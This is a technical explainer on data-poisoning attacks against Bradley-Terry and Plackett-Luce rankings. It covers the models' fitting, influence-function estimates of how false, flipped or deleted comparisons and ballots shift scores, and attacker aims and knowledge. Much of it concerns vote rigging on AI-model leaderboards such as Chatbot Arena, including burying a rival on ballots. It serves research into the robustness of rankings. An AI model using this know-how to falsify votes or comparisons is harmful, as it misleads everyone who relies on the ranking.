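# Adversarial manipulation of Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce rankings: attack budgets, targets and measures of success

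## How the two models turn comparisons into a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical method for ranking things using only a list of contests, each with a winner and a loser. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to ballots on which voters rank several candidates. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) list uses including chess, college sports, wine tasting, university rankings and the choice of fonts. Websites where the public votes between two anonymous AI models also use Bradley-Terry.

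When a ranking brings money or office, someone has a reason to tamper with the contest results behind it. They can add fake results, delete real ones, or swap winner and loser, and the same calculation then produces a different order. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2021) presented *Poisoning Attack against Estimating from Pairwise Comparisons* as the first systematic investigation of such attacks on pairwise ranking. The models are much older. Bradley-Terry dates from the late 1920s, and Plackett-Luce from work published in 1959 and 1975. Most of what an attacker can achieve follows from how the models work.

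An item is anything being ranked, such as a player, a candidate, an image or an AI model. A comparison is a record of one item beating another, and a ballot is one voter's ordered list of some or all items. The victim is the ranking procedure under attack.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The model gives each item i a number, its score θᵢ. The chance that i beats j in a single comparison is

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

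Items with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the stronger item a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Many authors work with exp(θᵢ), which they call the item's strength; item i's chance of winning is then its share of the two strengths combined. Ernst Zermelo devised the model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

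Under the model, if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Comparisons between B and C therefore carry information about A. This property also prevents the model from representing cycles. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), points out that no set of scores can reproduce the probabilities when rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. The model also assumes that comparisons are independent given the scores.

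### Fitting the scores

The running example has three items, A, B and C, with 20 comparisons for each pair. A beats B 11–9, A beats C 13–7, and B beats C 14–6. A has 24 wins in all, B has 23 and C has 13.

The usual way to find the scores is maximum likelihood: choose the scores that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Write wᵢⱼ for the number of times i beat j, and mᵢⱼ for the number of comparisons between them. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood,

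ℓ(θ) = Σ over pairs of [ wᵢⱼ log σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + wⱼᵢ log σ(θⱼ − θᵢ) ].

Calculus turns this into a condition that needs no calculus to state. Write pᵢⱼ for the modelled chance that i beats j. When θᵢ rises a little, each win over j pushes the log-likelihood up at the rate 1 − pᵢⱼ, and each loss to j pulls it down at the rate pᵢⱼ. A win over a much stronger opponent thus pushes hard, while a win over a weak one hardly pushes at all. At the maximum the pushes and pulls cancel for every item, which after a line of algebra gives

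wins of i = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ.

Under the fitted model, each item's expected number of wins over its schedule equals its actual number. Hamilton and colleagues call this the retrodictive criterion. In the running example, with C's score set to 0, the fitted scores are about 0.766 for A and 0.696 for B.

| Pair | Recorded result | Result expected under the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 11–9 | 10.35–9.65 |
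| A against C | 13–7 | 13.65–6.35 |
| B against C | 14–6 | 13.35–6.65 |

The fitted wins add up to the actual totals. A's 10.35 wins over B and 13.65 over C make 24, and the totals for B and C also match, at 23 and 13. The fitted results for individual pairs differ from the actual ones. B did better against C than A did, although A beat B, and no scores can reproduce that exactly.

For a given schedule of comparisons, the fitted scores therefore depend only on each item's total wins. A different set of results, 12–8 for A over B, 12–8 for A over C and 15–5 for B over C, has the same totals and so gives the same scores. If every pair is compared equally often, ranking the items by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. On an uneven schedule the two orders can differ, because an item that met strong opponents needs fewer wins to reach the same score.

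No formula gives the scores directly, so software finds them by repetition. Zermelo's own procedure starts from any positive strengths and replaces each one by

new strength of i = (wins of i) / Σⱼ [ mᵢⱼ / (strength of i + strength of j) ].

If every strength starts at 1, the first round on the running example gives A, B and C strengths of 1.2, 1.15 and 0.65, making A 1.85 times as strong as C. That ratio rises to 2.09 in the second round and eventually settles at 2.15, which is exp(0.766). The likelihood has a single peak, so the starting point does not affect the final strengths. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, proved that a slight regrouping of the terms reaches the same answer, in some cases more than a hundred times faster. Speed matters somewhat to attackers, who may have to refit the model many times to test possible changes.

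### What the data leave open

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them unchanged. The data therefore determine the scores only up to a common constant, which the analyst has to fix by convention. Fang and colleagues mention the two common choices, which are to set one item's score to zero or to make all the scores sum to zero. Under the second, the running example has scores of about 0.278, 0.209 and −0.487. A reported rise of 0.3 in one item's score is hard to interpret without knowing the convention, since under the zero-sum rule the other scores must fall by 0.3 in total.

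A more serious problem arises when some items are never compared, either directly or through other items. In the comparison graph, each point is an item and each link records how many times two items were compared. If the graph splits into two disconnected pieces, the scores in one piece can all shift together relative to those in the other without changing the likelihood. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that more data of the same kind will never determine how the two sets of scores compare.

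A connected graph does not guarantee a unique, finite fit. If A had won all 40 of its comparisons, the fitting condition would require 40 expected wins out of 40, so A's probability of winning each comparison would have to be exactly 1. No finite score gives that probability, so A's score would increase without limit. Scores also diverge if a group of items wins every comparison against the rest. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a unique, finite fit exists if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

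Real data sets often fail to meet Ford's condition, particularly when a new item has few results, so many analysts add a mild assumption that keeps scores near the middle. Newman recommends one equivalent to giving every item one win and one loss against an imaginary opponent of average strength. The software that *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes also adds comparisons with a hypothetical item. These additions have much more effect on an item with five comparisons than on one with thousands, where they matter little. Strictly, a victim that uses them is running a different method from plain maximum likelihood.

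The comparison graph also determines how precisely the difference between two items' scores can be estimated. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats the graph as an electrical network in which links with more comparisons conduct better. The error in the estimated difference depends largely on the effective resistance between the two items. Many direct comparisons, or many short paths through other items, make both the resistance and the error small. Effective resistance is calculated from the graph Laplacian, a square table with each item's number of comparisons on the diagonal and minus the number for each pair elsewhere. HodgeRank, discussed below, also uses the Laplacian.

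Computing a standard error requires weighting each link by mᵢⱼpᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ), so that lopsided pairings count for less. Between A and B in the running example, the direct link has a conductance of 4.99 and the path through C adds 2.19. The resistance is 1/7.19, or 0.139, and its square root, 0.37, is roughly the standard error of the difference. A's lead over B is only 0.07, so even without manipulation these data give little evidence about which of the two should rank first.

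### The Elo scale

Published ratings seldom show θ itself. Most convert it to the scale familiar from chess:

R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × θ.

The factor 400/ln 10 is about 173.7. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks AI models by the physical objects they design, uses this conversion and notes that a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. With the zero-sum convention, A, B and C have ratings of about 1048, 1036 and 915. A leads B by 12 points, which gives A a 51.7% chance of winning their next comparison. The standard error of that lead is about 65 points.

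Some descriptions give the factor as 400. Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes, says it multiplies its coefficients by 400 and adds 1000, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". The factor that produces the chess scale is 400 if the scores are exponents of 10 and 400/ln 10 if they are exponents of e. Anyone converting an attack's effect from scores into points needs to know which applies, because the first is 2.3 times the second.

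Elo is the name of both a rating scale and a procedure for updating ratings. In chess, a player's rating changes after each game by K × (result − expected result), where K is a fixed step size and the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) shows that the expected result in this rule is the Bradley-Terry probability on a different scale. However, the rule processes games one at a time and gives recent games more weight, while a Bradley-Terry fit uses all comparisons at once and weights them equally. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, checked the code of the AI leaderboard LMArena and found that it fits Bradley-Terry and rescales the result to look like Elo. The timing of a false vote on such a leaderboard therefore doesn't affect its weight in the final fit.

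### Ballots and the Plackett-Luce model

A ballot contains more than one comparison. The Plackett-Luce model treats it as a series of choices: the voter picks a favourite from all the items, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on down the list. At each step an item's chance is its share of the strengths still available. For a ballot that ranks items 1, 2, …, k in that order,

P(ballot) = Π for s = 1 to k − 1 of [ exp(θₛ) / (exp(θₛ) + exp(θₛ₊₁) + … + exp(θₖ)) ].

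The last item needs no factor because it is the only one left. If the ballot has only two items, the product is the single factor exp(θ₁) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂)), which is the Bradley-Terry probability.

For any number of items, the Plackett-Luce probability that a ballot places one item above another equals the Bradley-Terry probability for that pair. With the scores from the running example, A, B and C have strengths 2.15, 2.01 and 1. The ballot A, B, C has probability 2.15/5.16 × 2.01/3.01, or 27.8%. The other two ballots that place A above B are A, C, B at 13.9% and C, A, B at 10.0%. The three add up to 51.7%, which is also the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B. This agreement reflects Luce's choice axiom, the assumption underlying Plackett-Luce, under which the relative chance of choosing one item over another does not depend on which other items are available.

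Maximum likelihood works as before. The log-likelihood is the sum of the ballots' log-probabilities, and at the fitted scores the number of times voters chose an item must again equal the sum of its chances over every step at which it was still available. An item at the top of a ballot is available for only one step, whereas an item at the bottom stays available throughout and loses to every other item, so last place on a long ballot lowers an item's score more than last place on a short one. If a voter names only a first few choices, the ballot's probability is the product over those choices alone.

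Some analysts avoid the longer Plackett-Luce formula by splitting each ballot into pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry to them. A complete ballot of 10 items yields 45 comparisons. Fang and colleagues caution that comparisons from one ballot may depend on each other, although the Bradley-Terry fit assumes they are independent. Splitting ballots also means that an attacker's single false ballot can enter the data as dozens of false comparisons.

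### Other curves and other victims

Curves other than σ can also turn a difference in scores into a probability. The Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the cumulative normal curve, and Elo's original chess system was also based on the normal distribution. Hamilton and colleagues report that in practice the fitted results are usually very similar to Bradley-Terry's. A cruder option is a straight line, P(i beats j) = (1 + θᵢ − θⱼ)/2, which gives a valid probability only when the difference is between −1 and 1. The advantage of this linear model is that it can be fitted by ordinary least squares. It is the model attacked in the 2021 study by Ma and colleagues.

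HodgeRank generalises that idea. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, first boil each pair down to one number Yᵢⱼ, the observed advantage of i over j, and then choose the scores that minimise

Σ over pairs of mᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ − Yᵢⱼ)².

The advantage can be the difference between the two items' shares of wins, which corresponds to the linear model, or the logarithm of their odds, which corresponds to Bradley-Terry. In both cases, the scores solve a single system of linear equations whose coefficients form the graph Laplacian. With shares of wins, the running example has advantages of 0.1 for A over B, 0.3 for A over C and 0.4 for B over C, and the fitted scores are 0.133, 0.100 and −0.233. With log odds, A leads B by 0.058, equivalent to 10 Elo points, compared with 12 under maximum likelihood. Jiang and colleagues use the part of the data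 that no scores can explain to measure how much of the record is cyclic, with items beating one another in a loop, and so to judge whether a single ranking is reasonable.

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) instead scores items using a random walk on the comparison graph. From item i, the walker steps to item j with probability (1/d) × (the share of their comparisons that j won), where d is the largest number of opponents that any item has, and otherwise stays at i. Steps towards winners are therefore more likely than steps towards losers. An item's score is the fraction of time that the walker spends there in the long run. If the shares of wins match the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly, these scores are proportional to the items' strengths, because the walker then moves between any two items equally often in each direction. In the paper's simulations, the method was about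 as accurate as maximum likelihood.

In the running example d is 2, so from A the walker moves to B with probability 0.225 and to C with probability 0.175. In the long run the walker spends 42.2% of the time at A, 38.4% at B and 19.5% at C. Maximum likelihood gives strength shares of 41.7%, 38.9% and 19.4%. Both methods produce the same order, but A's lead over B is now 16.5 Elo points.

*A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2022) attacks HodgeRank and Rank Centrality, and the choice of ranking method affects what an attacker can accomplish. The earlier alternative results of 12–8, 12–8 and 15–5 leave every win total unchanged. Maximum likelihood gives the same scores as before, and so does HodgeRank when it uses shares of wins. Under Rank Centrality, however, A's lead over B grows from 16.5 points to 23.

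## How false comparisons and false ballots move the scores

At the fitted scores, each item's expected wins equal its actual wins. A false comparison breaks this equality, and refitting shifts the scores to restore it. An attacker can estimate the shift with a short calculation, without refitting the model, and use the estimate to judge which comparisons are worth falsifying.

### The effect of one false comparison

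Suppose an attacker adds one false result, "i beats j". Item i gains one win, but the new comparison also raises its expected wins by pᵢⱼ. That leaves i with a surplus of 1 − pᵢⱼ and j with an equal deficit. The surplus measures how surprising the result is. It is close to 0 if i was almost certain to win and close to 1 if i was almost certain to lose.

The existing data resist the change. If the gap between i and j widens by a small amount δ, i's expected wins over j rise by mᵢⱼpᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ) × δ. Let H be the graph Laplacian with the weights mᵢⱼpᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ) in place of plain counts. For a small change Δθ in the scores, HΔθ lists the changes in expected wins. Balance returns when those changes cancel the surplus and the deficit:

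HΔθ = (1 − pᵢⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ).

Here eᵢ − eⱼ is a list with 1 in i's position, −1 in j's and 0 everywhere else. H has no ordinary inverse, because adding a constant to every score changes no probability. Its pseudo-inverse H⁺ gives the solution in which the changes sum to zero:

Δθ ≈ (1 − pᵢⱼ) H⁺(eᵢ − eⱼ).

Deleting a real "i beats j" has the opposite effect. A flip that turns j's win into i's win combines a deletion and an insertion. Deleting "j beats i" contributes pᵢⱼ and inserting "i beats j" contributes 1 − pᵢⱼ, which add up to exactly 1:

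Δθ ≈ H⁺(eᵢ − eⱼ).

The surprise therefore drops out for flips. Between evenly matched items, a flip does about as much as two insertions.

Statisticians call this kind of estimate an influence function. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find small sets of votes whose removal reorders AI leaderboards. The Bradley-Terry version in the paper's appendix has an extra factor of p(1 − p) that does not follow from the paper's general formula.

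*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) studies graded comparisons, in which a judge records how strongly one item is preferred. It shows that a new comparison leaves all the scores unchanged if and only if it equals the value that the fitted scores predict. A plain win or loss can never equal a predicted probability strictly between 0 and 1, so every false win changes at least one score. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, it raises the weaker item's score and lowers the stronger item's.

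### Why thinly compared items move most

The electrical analogy from the previous section also applies to H⁺. Suppose the weights in H are conductances, and one unit of current enters the network at item i and leaves at item j. As Han and colleagues explain, H⁺(eᵢ − eⱼ) then lists the voltages at the items. These voltages are the score changes that a flip causes, and the voltage between i and j equals their effective resistance. The standard error of the gap between two items' scores is roughly the square root of that resistance, so one flip between them moves the gap by about the square of its standard error.

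An item with few comparisons has low conductance to the rest, so the same change in results moves its score further. If there are many items with equal scores, and each has N comparisons spread evenly over the others, one flip changes the gap between the two items involved by about 8/N. That is 14 Elo points when N is 100 and 0.14 when N is 10,000. Lopsided pairings count for less, so 100 comparisons of which the stronger item wins 95% have the same conductance as 19 comparisons between equals.

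Genuine comparisons elsewhere in the network also help. By Rayleigh's monotonicity principle from circuit theory, adding conductance to any link can lower the resistance between two items but never raise it.

The formula is least reliable for new items with few comparisons, whose scores an attacker can move the most. Suppose an item D joins the running example with four comparisons, all against C, of which it has won two. The link has a conductance of 1, so the formula predicts that flipping one of D's losses will raise D by 1.0 relative to C, or 174 Elo points. The actual increase is log 3, or 1.10, which is 191 points. Flipping D's other loss as well gives it a 4–0 record, for which no finite score exists.

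Insertions and deletions change the amount of data as well as the results, which causes part of the error in the formula for them. Much of that part disappears when the estimate is divided by 1 + pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)R for an insertion, or by 1 − pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)R for a deletion, where R is the effective resistance between i and j. Huang and colleagues offer this correction as an option, called the one-step Newton approximation.

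On a large data set, the plain formula works well for small attacks, and the combined effect of several false comparisons is roughly the sum of their separate effects. Fleisig and colleagues also note that repeating a comparison shifts a Bradley-Terry fit nearly in proportion to the number of repeats. In their simulations, AI models in second to fourth place were harder to move than models further down. They attribute this partly to the leaders' scores being based on more comparisons.

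### False results in the running example

A leads B by 0.070 in the running example. The conductance is 4.99 between A and B, 4.33 between A and C, and 4.44 between B and C. The table compares the formula's estimates with those from a full refit.

| Change to the data | Estimated change in A's lead over B | Change after refitting | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip one A-over-B win | −0.139 | −0.139 | B leads by 0.070 |
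| Add "B beats A" | −0.072 | −0.070 | A and B tie |
| Delete one "A beats B" | −0.067 | −0.070 | A and B tie |
| Flip one A-over-C win | −0.070 | −0.070 | A and B tie |
| Flip two A-over-C wins | −0.141 | −0.138 | B leads by 0.068 |
| Add "C beats A" | −0.048 | −0.046 | A leads by 0.023 |
| Add "B beats C" | −0.023 | −0.022 | A leads by 0.047 |

Flipping one of the 60 comparisons is enough to swap A and B. Flipping two of A's wins over C also puts B first, even though B is not in either comparison. The last two rows show that a false result has a larger effect when it was unlikely. C had only a 32% chance of beating A, so a false win for C over A reduces A's lead about twice as much as a false win for B over C, which was already likely.

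When one A-over-C win is flipped, B draws level with A because A's score falls by more than B's. Under the zero-sum convention, A falls by 0.073, B falls by 0.003 and C rises by 0.076.

### Comparisons that do not involve the target

An attacker can therefore promote a target item by lowering the score of the rival ranked just above it. If every pair of items has the same conductance, flipping a comparison raises one of its two items and lowers the other by the same amount, leaving all other scores unchanged. Flipping one of the rival's wins over a third item then closes the gap between target and rival by half as much as flipping one of the rival's wins over the target. The ratio in the running example was close to this.

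On an uneven network, the other items' scores usually change too. Each score changes by the average of the changes in its opponents' scores, weighted by the conductance of its links to them. If the scores of the opponents that an item has met most often fall, the item's own score falls somewhat too.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, built an attack that uses this effect against Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard since renamed LMArena. They argue informally that any new vote must change the target's score, because that score depends on its opponents' scores. This is slightly overstated, since the changes in the opponents' scores cancel on a balanced network. Even then, the target's rank can change. In one of their simulations on a leaderboard of 129 models, the target rose from 92nd place to 87th or 86th, depending on the voting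 strategy, although none of the new votes included it.

Under the same conditions, attackers who manipulated only the target's own comparisons did not improve its rank. Two of these strategies lowered it by three places. Both filled the remaining votes with ties or random choices, which tend to raise weak models and lower strong ones, and this may have moved some lower-ranked models above the target.

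The formula also makes it cheap to search for the best comparison to falsify. Suppose that the attacker wants to raise target t relative to rival r. H⁺ is symmetric, so the attacker can compute a single list of voltages, v = H⁺(eₜ − eᵣ), and read every effect from it. Adding "i beats j" changes the gap θₜ − θᵣ by about

(1 − pᵢⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ).

The largest voltage difference in the network is always between t and r, which Han and colleagues call the maximum principle. To first order, then, no single flip helps the target more than turning one of its losses to the rival into a win. For insertions and deletions, a more surprising result can make up for a smaller voltage difference. Deleting the target's loss to a very weak opponent gives a push of nearly 1, compared with about 0.5 for a loss to a close rival. On a balanced network, the voltage difference between the target and the weak opponent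 is about half that between the target and the rival, so the two deletions help the target about equally.

Both kinds appear among the votes that Huang and colleagues removed from Chatbot Arena data. They swapped the top two models by deleting losses by one of them to much weaker models, and swapped the 10th and 11th by deleting a single vote between those two. Every vote they removed involved at least one of the two models that changed places. This is compatible with the simulation by Min and colleagues, because a vote that leaves out the target can still involve its rival.

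### Win totals and the Borda count

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, m, flips need no approximation. The fitting condition is then

(wins of i)/m = Σ over j ≠ i of σ(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Now add one half to both sides. Since σ(0) is one half, this amounts to letting the sum on the right include i itself:

(wins of i)/m + ½ = Σ over all k of σ(θᵢ − θₖ).

The right-hand side is now the same increasing function of the item's score for every item, so one item scores higher than another exactly when it has more wins. Flips don't change the number of comparisons, so this remains true during an attack that uses only flips. In the running example, A leads B by 24 wins to 23. Flipping an A-over-B win puts B ahead by 24 to 23, and flipping an A-over-C win ties A and B at 23.

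Counting wins in this way is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, and the candidate with the most points wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the link for systems that learn from people's choices between a chatbot's answers. With unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their average chance of being preferred to the others. The result does not require people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it still holds with a penalty that keeps the scores close to zero.

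One of their examples has three items, X, Y and Z. X beats each of the others 60% of the time, and Y beats Z 90% of the time. Although X wins a majority against both, Y ranks first because its wins against Z raise its average share of wins to 65%, compared with 60% for X.

Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who label data for AI systems have the same reason. Fleisig and colleagues apply the idea to leaderboards, where a supporter of A can vote for C over B, whatever the quality of the answers, to keep B low in the ranking.

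The link to the Borda count fails when some pairs are compared more often than others. With 100 comparisons for each pair among X, Y and Z, and the shares of wins given above, Y leads X by 0.15. If the comparisons between Y and Z fall from 100 to 10 and Y still wins 90% of them, X leads Y by 0.27. The order changes because Y's best results now carry much less weight, even if every recorded outcome is honest. An attacker who can influence which pairs are compared may therefore not need false votes.

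Fleisig and colleagues state the equivalence without this condition, although comparisons in their data were uneven. One Claude model took part in 14,000 and the next most active model in 10,000. Min and colleagues note that a leaderboard may show newly released models more often. On such data, the Borda count still gives the right direction for a false vote, because by the maximum principle a loss for the rival never lowers the target's score relative to the rival's. However, the Borda count does not give the size of the vote's effect or guarantee the final order.

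### The effect of one false ballot

Since a Plackett-Luce ballot is a series of choices, its push on an item is

In the Plackett-Luce model, one ballot's contribution to the gradient of the log-likelihood, with respect to an item's log-strength, is (1 if the voter chose the item at some step, otherwise 0) − (the sum of the item's chances of being chosen over all the steps at which it was available).

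If four items have equal scores, each remaining item has a 1/4 chance of being chosen at the first step, 1/3 at the second and 1/2 at the third. The item in first place gets a push of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, second place gets 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 = 0.42, and third place gets 1 − 1/4 − 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.08. The voter never chooses the last item, so its push is −(1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2) = −1.08.

Last place therefore hurts an item more than first place helps it. Suppose a voter's honest ballot has the rival second and the favourite third, which changes the favourite's standing relative to the rival by −0.5. If the voter promotes the favourite by exchanging it with the item in first place, the change becomes +0.33, a gain of 0.83. If the voter instead buries the rival by exchanging it with the item in last place, the change becomes +1.0, a gain of 1.5. Making both exchanges gives +1.83.

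The difference grows with the length of the ballot. With 10 items of equal strength, first place pushes an item by 0.90 and last place by −1.93, and the top six places all push upwards. With 100 such items, first place pushes by 0.99 and last place by −4.19. Last place also pushes a strong item down further than a weak one. With the scores from the running example, the ballot B, C, A pushes A by −1.10, whereas the ballot A, B, C pushes C by only −0.53.

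This tactic is hard to use when ballots name only a first choice, because voters cannot single out the rival. Among four equal items, such a ballot pushes the favourite up by 0.75 and each of the others down by 0.25.

As before, multiplying the pushes by H⁺ gives the score changes, but H is now computed from ballots. At each step of each existing ballot, the conductance between any two items still available increases by the product of their chances of being chosen next. With only two items, this product is the Bradley-Terry weight p(1 − p). *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) uses a closely related Laplacian to bound the error of a Plackett-Luce fit.

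### Whole ballots and ballots split into pairs

Splitting ballots into pairs and fitting Bradley-Terry changes the effect a false ballot can have. The table gives the approximate effect, in Elo points, of adding one ballot to 240 honest ballots over four items. Each of the 24 possible orders appears ten times among the honest ballots, so all four scores start out equal.

| Place on the false ballot | Push, Plackett-Luce | Score change, Plackett-Luce | Push, split into pairs | Score change, split into pairs |
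|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.75 | +0.85 | +1.5 | +1.09 |
| Second | +0.42 | +0.47 | +0.5 | +0.36 |
| Third | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.5 | −0.36 |
| Last | −1.08 | −1.23 | −1.5 | −1.09 |

Splitting only slightly changes the total effect on the gap between first and last, which is 2.1 points under Plackett-Luce and 2.2 after splitting. But it spaces the places evenly, as in the Borda count, so promoting a favourite by one place has the same effect as demoting a rival by one. Different false ballots therefore work best under the two procedures.

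Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce can also produce different rankings from honest ballots. One example is the pair of ballots B, A, C and C, A, B, a pattern that Siththaranjan and colleagues use in a proof about voting rules. Each item beats each of the others once, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score. Plackett-Luce puts A first by log √2, or 60 Elo points, because A is second on both ballots, while B and C each have a first place that does not make up for a last place. The ballots A, B, C and C, B, A contain the same pairwise results but lead Plackett-Luce to put B first.

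Published attacks on Plackett-Luce fits seem to be rare, so how well burying works against a real Plackett-Luce ranking remains largely untested. The figures for ballots above follow from the model, not from a tested attack. The nearest work concerns rankings that are not fitted to voters' ballots. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) studies fake users who raise or lower chosen items in a ranking by frequency, where each user's data is randomised for privacy before collection. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023) studies false clicks and altered result lists that mislead an algorithm while it learns which results to show first.

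## What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A visitor who votes on a public website and an employee who can edit its database can both falsify comparisons, but they have very different powers over the ranking. Researchers describe these differences with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Published attacks differ on all three points, so two attacks that use the same number of false comparisons may differ greatly in difficulty.

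All of these attacks are forms of data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that a method learns from. Systems such as image classifiers also face evasion, in which an attacker slightly alters a picture after training has ended so that the classifier mislabels it. Ma and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that evasion has no counterpart in ranking. A ranking method turns the collected comparisons into one list and takes no new inputs afterwards, so the attacker has to corrupt the comparisons before the fit. The attacker also cannot make the tiny adjustments that work on pictures, because each comparison can only be present or absent, won or lost.

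### Aims as formulas

An untargeted attack only seeks to make the ranking worse. Ma and colleagues express this as

d(true ranking, ranking from honest data) ≤ d(true ranking, ranking from poisoned data).

They call d a measure of similarity, but the inequality makes sense only if d is a distance, such as the Kendall tau distance. An attack that changes nothing also satisfies it, so in practice the attacker tries to make the right-hand side large.

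The true ranking is usually unknown. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, use the ranking from the original data as the reference instead. They measure agreement with it by the Kendall tau coefficient, which changes only when two items trade places and so gives an attacker no sign of progress before that. For the search they therefore replace it with a smooth version, the average over all pairs of

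s × tanh((θₐ − θ_b)/T),

where s is 1 if the reference ranks a above b and −1 otherwise, and T is a small constant. Pairs with a wide gap count almost fully, and near-ties count for little. In the running example with T = 0.1, the smooth version starts at 0.87. Flipping one A-over-B win lowers it to 0.47, while the coefficient itself drops from 1 to 1/3.

Targeted attacks seek a particular outcome. To swap two items, the attacker needs to change the sign of θᵢ − θⱼ. To promote or demote a target t, the attacker needs to change its rank, which is

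1 + (the number of items whose score is higher than θₜ).

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, uses Up(M, x) and Down(M, x) to denote moving model M up or down by x places. Most single votes leave every rank unchanged, so rank, like the Kendall tau coefficient, is a poor guide for a search. Min and colleagues compared several substitutes and chose the gap between the target's score and the score of the model one place above it.

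Entry to the top k requires the target's score to be at least the k-th highest among the other items. If k is 1, the target becomes the designated winner. In their 2022 study, Ma and colleagues write this aim in two ways, as a set of rankings and as a set of scores:

{ rankings with t in first place } and { scores with θᵢ ≤ θₜ for every other item i }.

The set of score lists in which A scores highest is convex, because if A has the highest score in two lists, it also has the highest score in any weighted average of them. The set is defined by a short list of linear inequalities, which standard optimisation methods handle well. Averaging two rankings that put A first may not produce a ranking. If B is second and C third in one, and the reverse in the other, the average puts both in place 2.5. A search over rankings therefore has to choose among separate orders, and their number grows very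 quickly with the number of items.

The inequalities also allow a tie. Adding one "B beats A" to the running example ties A and B, which satisfies the condition for B even though the published list might still show A first. An attacker who wants a clear win can require a small margin. Convexity applies to the scores, not to the data, which come in whole comparisons. The exception is a flip-only attack on data with the same number of comparisons for every pair, where the attacker can state the condition in win totals instead of scores.

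For larger k, the top-k condition is not convex. Suppose a target with a score of 0 needs to finish in the top two of three items. It succeeds if its rivals have scores of −1 and 3, or of 3 and −1. Averaging these two cases gives both rivals a score of 1, which puts the target last. The attacker can avoid this by choosing one rival to overtake, which leaves a single linear inequality. Oyarhoseini and colleagues choose the item at the edge of the top k and identify it again after every change.

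The most demanding aim is to produce a complete target ranking. In *Perturbation Sensitivity of Maximum-Likelihood Pairwise Ranking in Computational Decision Systems*, Yao, Zheng and Long (2026) look for the flips that minimise the Kendall tau distance between the fitted ranking and the target ranking, so a fitted ranking close to the target counts as partial success.

| Aim | Condition on the scores after the attack | Convex? |
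|---|---|---|
| Untargeted damage | The ranking is as far as possible from the reference | Generally not |
| Swap i and j, with j now ahead | θᵢ > θⱼ | Yes |
| Raise t to place k or better | θₜ ≥ the k-th highest of the other scores | Only if k = 1 |
| Lower t to place k or worse | θₜ ≤ the (k − 1)-th highest of the other scores | Only if k is last place |
| Make t the winner | θₜ ≥ every other score | Yes |
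| Impose a full ranking | θ₁ ≥ θ₂ ≥ … ≥ θₙ, with items numbered in the target order | Yes |

A company with several models on a leaderboard may not mind which of them wins. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, also allow for smaller leaderboards within the main one, such as a list of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The company's payoff is

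Σ over leaderboards L of ν(L) × (1 if one of its models ranks first on L, otherwise 0),

where ν(L) is the importance of L to the company and the weights add up to 1. This would explain why OpenAI submitted open-weight models to Arena although they were clearly weaker than its flagship models.

### What the attacker can see

Ma and colleagues (2022) divide the attacker's knowledge into four cases, according to whether the attacker has access to all the comparisons or only some, and whether it sees the victim's scores or only its ranking. They split the data into an accessible part, w_k, which the attacker can both read and change, and an inaccessible part, w_u, although a later paragraph describes the attacker changing w_u, apparently by mistake. On a real website, an attacker can often do only one of these things. For example, Chatbot Arena has published large sets of past votes, which anyone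 can read but outsiders cannot edit.

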